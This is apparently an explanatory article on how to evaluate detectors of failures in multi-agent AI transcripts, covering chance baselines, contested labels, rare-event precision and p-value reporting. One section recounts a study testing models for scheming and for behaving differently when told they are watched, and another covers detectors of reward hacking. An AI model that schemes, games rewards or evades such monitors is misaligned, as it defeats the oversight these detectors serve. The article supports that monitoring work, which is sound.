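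RAFFLES found 51.6% of decisive steps for the generated systems and 27.6% for the hand-crafted one. Naagarajan and Streif estimate that it beat the best position rule by 36 percentage points for the generated systems (95% interval 25 to 46) and by 16 points for the hand-crafted one (95% interval 2 to 29), so the lead on the hand-crafted system may be quite small. Zhu and colleagues also list a score of 41.4% on the hand-crafted system for FAMAS, which needs to re-run the agents. *DeFA* (2026) gives scores of 22% to 27% for the step-by-step method on all 184 runs, where a random guess would be right about 9.5% of the time.

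Random guessing is easy to beat here because the labels are unevenly spread. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) points out that decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early. Zhu and colleagues report that 34 of the 126 labels in the generated systems are on the second step. Always naming the second step would therefore be right 27% of the time, more often than any method in the original study, although nobody could have chosen that rule without seeing the labels.

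The labels for the responsible agent are even more uneven. In the hand-crafted system, an agent called WebSurfer was responsible for 33 of the 58 failures, so always blaming WebSurfer is right 57% of the time. The best method in the original study named the right agent 55% of the time, which is slightly below that figure but far above the published random baseline of 12%. That baseline is doubtful, because no transcript involved more than five agents, so a random guess among them would be right at least 20% of the time.

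### When the labels allow only one right answer

Labels can make a good detector look bad if they are wrong or accept only one of several reasonable answers. The experts who labelled Who&When were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, though they later discussed these cases until they agreed. For *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of the 14, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own possible mistake. In seven, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of attempts on the 15 runs with clear labels, but in only 7% on the other 14.

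The original prompt was also partly responsible for GPT-4o's low accuracy. Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the transcripts and added a reminder of the human labellers' instructions to the prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy with the all-at-once method on the hand-crafted system rose from 6% to 24%. It may have made some of its earlier errors by miscounting steps.

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) attribute the near-random scores mainly to the assumption that every failure has one decisive step. They built MP-Bench, a set of 289 transcripts in which three experts independently judged every step. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed for a failure, only 16.2% were blamed by all three, and 56.1% were blamed by only one. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases.

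MP-Bench therefore ranks the steps by their number of expert votes. A language model analyses each transcript three times, and its answers produce a second ranking in the same way. To compare the rankings, In and colleagues use a score called nDCG. Each step the model lists earns credit based on its expert votes, and this credit is divided by log₂(1 + the step's position in the list). The score is the total credit divided by the total for a perfect ranking, so it lies between 0 and 1.

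On transcripts from a hand-crafted system, six models scored between 0.29 and 0.44, while a random ranking scored 0.13. On transcripts from automatically generated systems, random ranking scored 0.31, and five of the six models scored between 0.67 and 0.79. The sixth, o3-mini, scored 0.39. On a version of nDCG that gives relatively more credit for steps with few votes, o3-mini scored 0.41 and random ranking 0.42. So o3-mini did not do substantially better than random on these transcripts, although In and colleagues say that all the models did.

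MP-Bench shows that experts often disagree about what caused a failure, but it does not show that this disagreement caused the low scores on Who&When. The MP-Bench study changed both the labels and the scoring, used mostly newer models and let each model answer three times. Some of the single votes may also be mistakes rather than legitimate differences of opinion.

Disagreement about which step is the right answer is unlikely, on its own, to lower a good detector's score to chance on a long transcript. Suppose three steps in a 50-step transcript are equally good answers, and the label records one of them. A perfect detector that picks one of the three at random would match the label a third of the time, while a random guess would match it one time in 50.

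A detector can score below chance, however, if it detects something other than what the labels record. Naagarajan and Streif asked a Mistral model to find the decisive step in 39 failed airline customer-service runs. It was right 5% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Most of the labels marked the point where the agent gave up, but the model tended to choose earlier steps. After Naagarajan and Streif explained the labelling convention in the prompt, its accuracy rose to 31%, still far below the 67% it would have scored by always choosing the last step.

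Researchers can avoid uncertain labels by causing the failures themselves. To build Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs, researchers inserted an error into each of many successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, so the right answer is known (*ReCast*, 2026). *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes the single-agent runs because detectors already find nearly all the errors in them. Better labels may not be the only reason for these high scores, since inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

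### Far from random and still wrong

A significance test can rule out luck, but not consistent errors in the detector. In 2026, researchers testing language models for scheming (secretly pursuing a goal while appearing to comply) found two such errors in their own detectors. In each run, a memo told a model either that it was being evaluated or that it was in real use, and the model then worked on a simulated computer for up to 20 turns. OpenAI's o1 seemed to misbehave 40 percentage points more often when told it was in real use, by far the largest difference between the two conditions in the project.

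A bug in the detector caused the difference. Some tasks began with a results file that contained only an empty list. When the model spent its first turn reading files, the detector found the required items missing from the results file and recorded a covert violation. One violation on any turn counted against the whole run. Of the 712 affected runs, 676 were false positives. After the researchers fixed the detector, o1's difference fell to zero.

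The bug affected almost every run in which a model read a file before writing one, so the false alarms were very consistent. If a model read first more often in one condition, the detector would report a difference between conditions, and more runs would make that difference more statistically significant.

Several baselines could have exposed the bug if people had labelled the real violations in some of the runs. The false flags all fell on the first turn, so swapping flags between runs would not have moved them, and the detector would have done no better than its surrogates. A rule that flags the first turn of every run would have matched the detector. Flags placed at random would probably have done better, because some would have landed near later violations.

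When a single flag counts against the whole run, even occasional false alarms get many runs flagged. Running a random detector through the same scoring would have exposed this separate problem. The evaluator could also have scored a run in which the agent does nothing. That test requires no labels and would have triggered the bug immediately.

The other fault was that the detector looked only for secret attempts to interfere and missed open objections. In one scenario, a model learned of a plan to deploy a harmful AI system alongside it. The detector flagged Claude Opus 4.6 in 12% of 60 runs, which made the model look almost indifferent. The researchers then built a second detector that recognised both kinds of response. It found that the model had responded in every run and had objected openly in 88% of them, for example by recommending against deployment in its report. Another model, Minimax-M3,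 responded openly in 79% of its runs in this scenario, but the researchers had almost dropped it from the study because the first detector flagged it so rarely. The second detector agreed with a human labeller on all 35 transcripts that the researchers had set aside to check it, although only one person labelled them.

If the labels covered only secret interference, no comparison with chance would have revealed this fault, because the first detector counted secret interference correctly. If the labels covered every response, the detector could still have beaten chance. Suppose an evaluator combines the 60 Claude runs, seven of which the detector flagged, with 60 control runs in which the model had nothing to respond to and the detector flagged nothing. If the evaluator shuffled the seven flags among all 120 runs, all seven would land on Claude runs only about 0.6% of the time. The detector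 would easily beat chance even though it missed 53 of the 60 responses.

A simple rule would be more likely to reveal what the detector missed. For example, searching each report for phrases such as "recommend against" would probably find many of the open objections. The researchers found both faults by reading transcripts, and they believe reading ten at the start would have been enough.

### When events are rare

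Even a detector with accurate labels and very few errors can produce mostly false alarms. Kucharski's *Small hallucinations, big problems* gives the example of a language model that searches news reports for an event that happens on one day in 1,000. The model detects 99% of real events and raises a false alarm on 1% of other days.

A detector could catch 99 of the 100 events in 100,000 transcript steps but also flag 1% of the other 99,900 steps, which is 999 false alarms. Only 99 of its 1,098 flags would be correct, a precision of 9%. That is still 90 times the 0.1% precision expected from the same number of random flags, which would catch only about one of the 100 events.

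In general, if a share π of steps are events, the detector catches a share *s* of them and it flags a share *f* of the other steps, then

precision = π*s*/(π*s* + (1 − π)*f*).

When events are rare, precision depends mainly on how the false-alarm rate compares with the event rate. In this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% for half of the flags to be correct.

Test sets often hide this problem because events are far more common in them than in practice. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) tested six language models as detectors of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. The test set had similar numbers of hacked and honest responses. One of the best detectors, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had an AUROC of 0.960, an accuracy of 93.4% and a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. If the test set was evenly split, the last two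 figures imply that the detector caught about 89% of the hacked responses.

The table shows how the precision of three detectors would change if the behaviour became rarer but their error rates stayed the same. The last column is for the detector that Naagarajan and Streif built from a model's internal activations, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. They published its precision at failure rates of 5% and 1%, and those figures imply that it catches about 63% of failures.

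| Share of cases with the behaviour | Kucharski's example | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Naagarajan and Streif's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 98% | 86% |
| 5% | 84% | 68% | 25% |
| 1% | 50% | 29% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 4% | 0.6% |

Gemini would probably do worse on agent transcripts than its figures suggest. Quan and colleagues found that the four strongest detectors they could compare across all the sources caught a smaller share of hacked responses, by 25 to 28 percentage points, in transcripts with several turns and tool use.

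A second detector can remove many false alarms, but only if it makes different mistakes. In the 100,000-step example, a second detector with the same error rates could check the 1,098 flags. If its errors were independent of the first detector's, it would keep 98 of the 99 correct flags and about ten of the 999 false ones, so precision would rise from 9% to 91%. If both detectors wrongly flagged the same kinds of message, most of the false alarms would remain.

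### What to report with a p-value

A p-value depends on the amount of data as well as on how much better than chance the detector is. Suppose a detector catches 6% of events when random flags would catch 5%. With 100 independent events, it gets six hits instead of five, and the p-value is 0.38. With 10,000 independent events, it gets 600 hits instead of 500, and the p-value is a few in a million, although the detector still misses 94% of events.

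A small sample can also give a significant result that leaves the detector's quality uncertain. In the 200-step example, the detector caught five of ten events and beat randomly scattered flags, but the 95% interval for its recall runs from 19% to 81%, even if the events are independent.

A hit count is more informative when reported with the number expected by chance and the null baseline that produced that number. Recall and precision should have confidence intervals that account for correlation between steps, usually by resampling whole transcripts or tasks. Comparing the detector's score with that of a simple rule on the same transcripts shows how much the detector adds. Readers also need to know how many versions of the detector the evaluator tried before choosing the one reported.

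The evaluator should also give the event rate in the test set and estimate precision at the rate expected in use. Naagarajan and Streif did this for their failure detector and concluded that it should rank runs for human review, not replace reviewers. The precision needed depends on how the flags are used. At 9% precision, a person has to check about 11 flagged steps to find one event. That is much less work than reading 1,000 unflagged steps, but 9% would be far too low if each flag automatically stopped an agent.

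When experts disagree about a behaviour, it also helps to score one expert's labels against another's, using the same measure as for the detector. A detector that finds 35% of the steps one expert marked is doing almost as well as a person if a second expert finds only 40% of them.
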